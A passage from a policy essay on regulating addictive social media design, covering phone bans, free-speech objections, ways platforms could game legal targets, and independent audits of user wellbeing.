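Groups can coordinate without a law. Colleges could discourage social media at certain hours, and groups could take breaks together through the economists' company, Nomo. Bursztyn and colleagues say it is unclear whether many people will join such schemes. A school phone ban is easier to sustain because it covers all the students at once. By early 2026, 34 American states and the District of Columbia had banned or restricted phones in schools.

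Bursztyn and colleagues doubt that broad limits make sense for adults, many of whom benefit from social media. They are also unsure that breaking up large platforms would help, since people could feel the same pressure to join several smaller ones. A more promising option may be to make platforms work together, so that the student could see her friends' videos from a service she preferred. The ACCESS Act, a bill in the US Senate, would require this, but it was still in committee when they wrote.

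### Objections

ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, calls addictive design a "made-up category". It argues that social media addiction isn't a recognised disorder, that the Commission has no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction, and that a rule against excessive use could equally apply to a gripping book.

Calling these systems "addictive" overstates the evidence, but the case for an off switch doesn't depend on a medical diagnosis. Most of Allcott and colleagues' participants set limits that restricted their own use without being paid to, which readers of gripping books rarely do. A law could define excessive use as more than people say in advance they want, and regulators could measure it. This would also answer much of the objection that such a law is paternalistic, because users would set the standard and adults who like autoplay could keep it.

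The case for measures that bind a whole group is weaker. On the campuses in the experiment, 40% of TikTok users would not have agreed to switch off everyone's accounts unless they were paid. A ban would override their preference, whereas opening the comments to everyone would do them little harm.

Free-expression objections have already affected several laws. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as protected speech when the platform applies its own standards, but left open whether that holds when an algorithm responds only to how users behave. In 2025, a federal appeals court allowed California to keep enforcing most of its law on addictive feeds, but blocked a rule that hid like counts from minors by default. In France, 张 reports, the Constitutional Council stopped a ban on social media for under-15s over problems with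 free expression, privacy and age checks.

Lawmakers can reduce the conflict with free speech by regulating how a product delivers posts rather than which posts it delivers. A rule against midnight notifications, for example, applies equally to every opinion. Rules about ranking are harder to defend, because ranking affects which speech people see, and a government that set the ranking could favour its allies. Requiring an off switch for ranking avoids this problem by letting readers choose. Age checks remain a problem, since a platform may have to collect information about all its users to find out which ones are children.

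A legal target can also become a poor proxy for what people want. Suppose a regulator told platforms to shorten the average session. The six-second wait in the Danish experiment reduced daily use but lengthened sessions, so the regulator would have penalised a platform for adding it. A platform could meet the target by encouraging shorter, more frequent visits.

Counting features has the same weakness. AK Europa describes a study that used a 55-question checklist and found at least 40 addiction-promoting elements on both Instagram and TikTok. The checklist is useful for finding things to investigate. But if the law allowed at most 30 such elements, a company could remove ten that hardly mattered and make its recommendations more addictive.

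### Measuring results that the company can't train on

A measure is harder to game if the system never receives it. An independent body could choose users at random each year and ask how long they had meant to stay on the service, whether they would spend the time the same way again and how often they saw friends. It would publish the overall result but keep individual answers from the company. The ranking system couldn't learn to show a funny video just before the survey, because it would have no data on who was taking part or when.

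The company would still see the published results and could keep whichever designs did well, so the number of attempts matters. Suppose 1% of possible designs would get the top survey score without helping anyone. If the company tests four designs chosen at random and keeps the best scorer, it has about a 4% chance of keeping one of these. If it tests 500, the chance is more than 99%. An auditor should therefore limit how often a company can be tested and change some of the questions each time. A quantilizer provides the same protection by limiting how hard a system optimises.

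For a companion app, the auditor would also have to survey former users and people who never used it, since current users' answers could hide the harm.

The Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to undergo independent annual audits and to give approved researchers access to some of their data. But platforms choose and pay their auditors, and the audits check whether platforms comply with the law, not whether their users are better off. Researchers can also measure feeds from outside with browser extensions, as Milli and colleagues and Stray and colleagues did, but extensions can't reach the phone apps where people spend much of their time. Bursztyn and colleagues point to a Knight-Georgetown Institute proposal to require platforms to publish analyses of their algorithms' effects. These analyses would be more convincing if someone other than the platforms collected the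 data.

Cost limits what an auditor can measure. Detecting a small change in wellbeing can take hundreds of thousands of people, but Allcott and colleagues tested time limits with about 2,000. An auditor could repeat that test on each large platform every year. The larger wellbeing studies could be saved for major changes, such as adding a companion chatbot to an app that millions of teenagers use.
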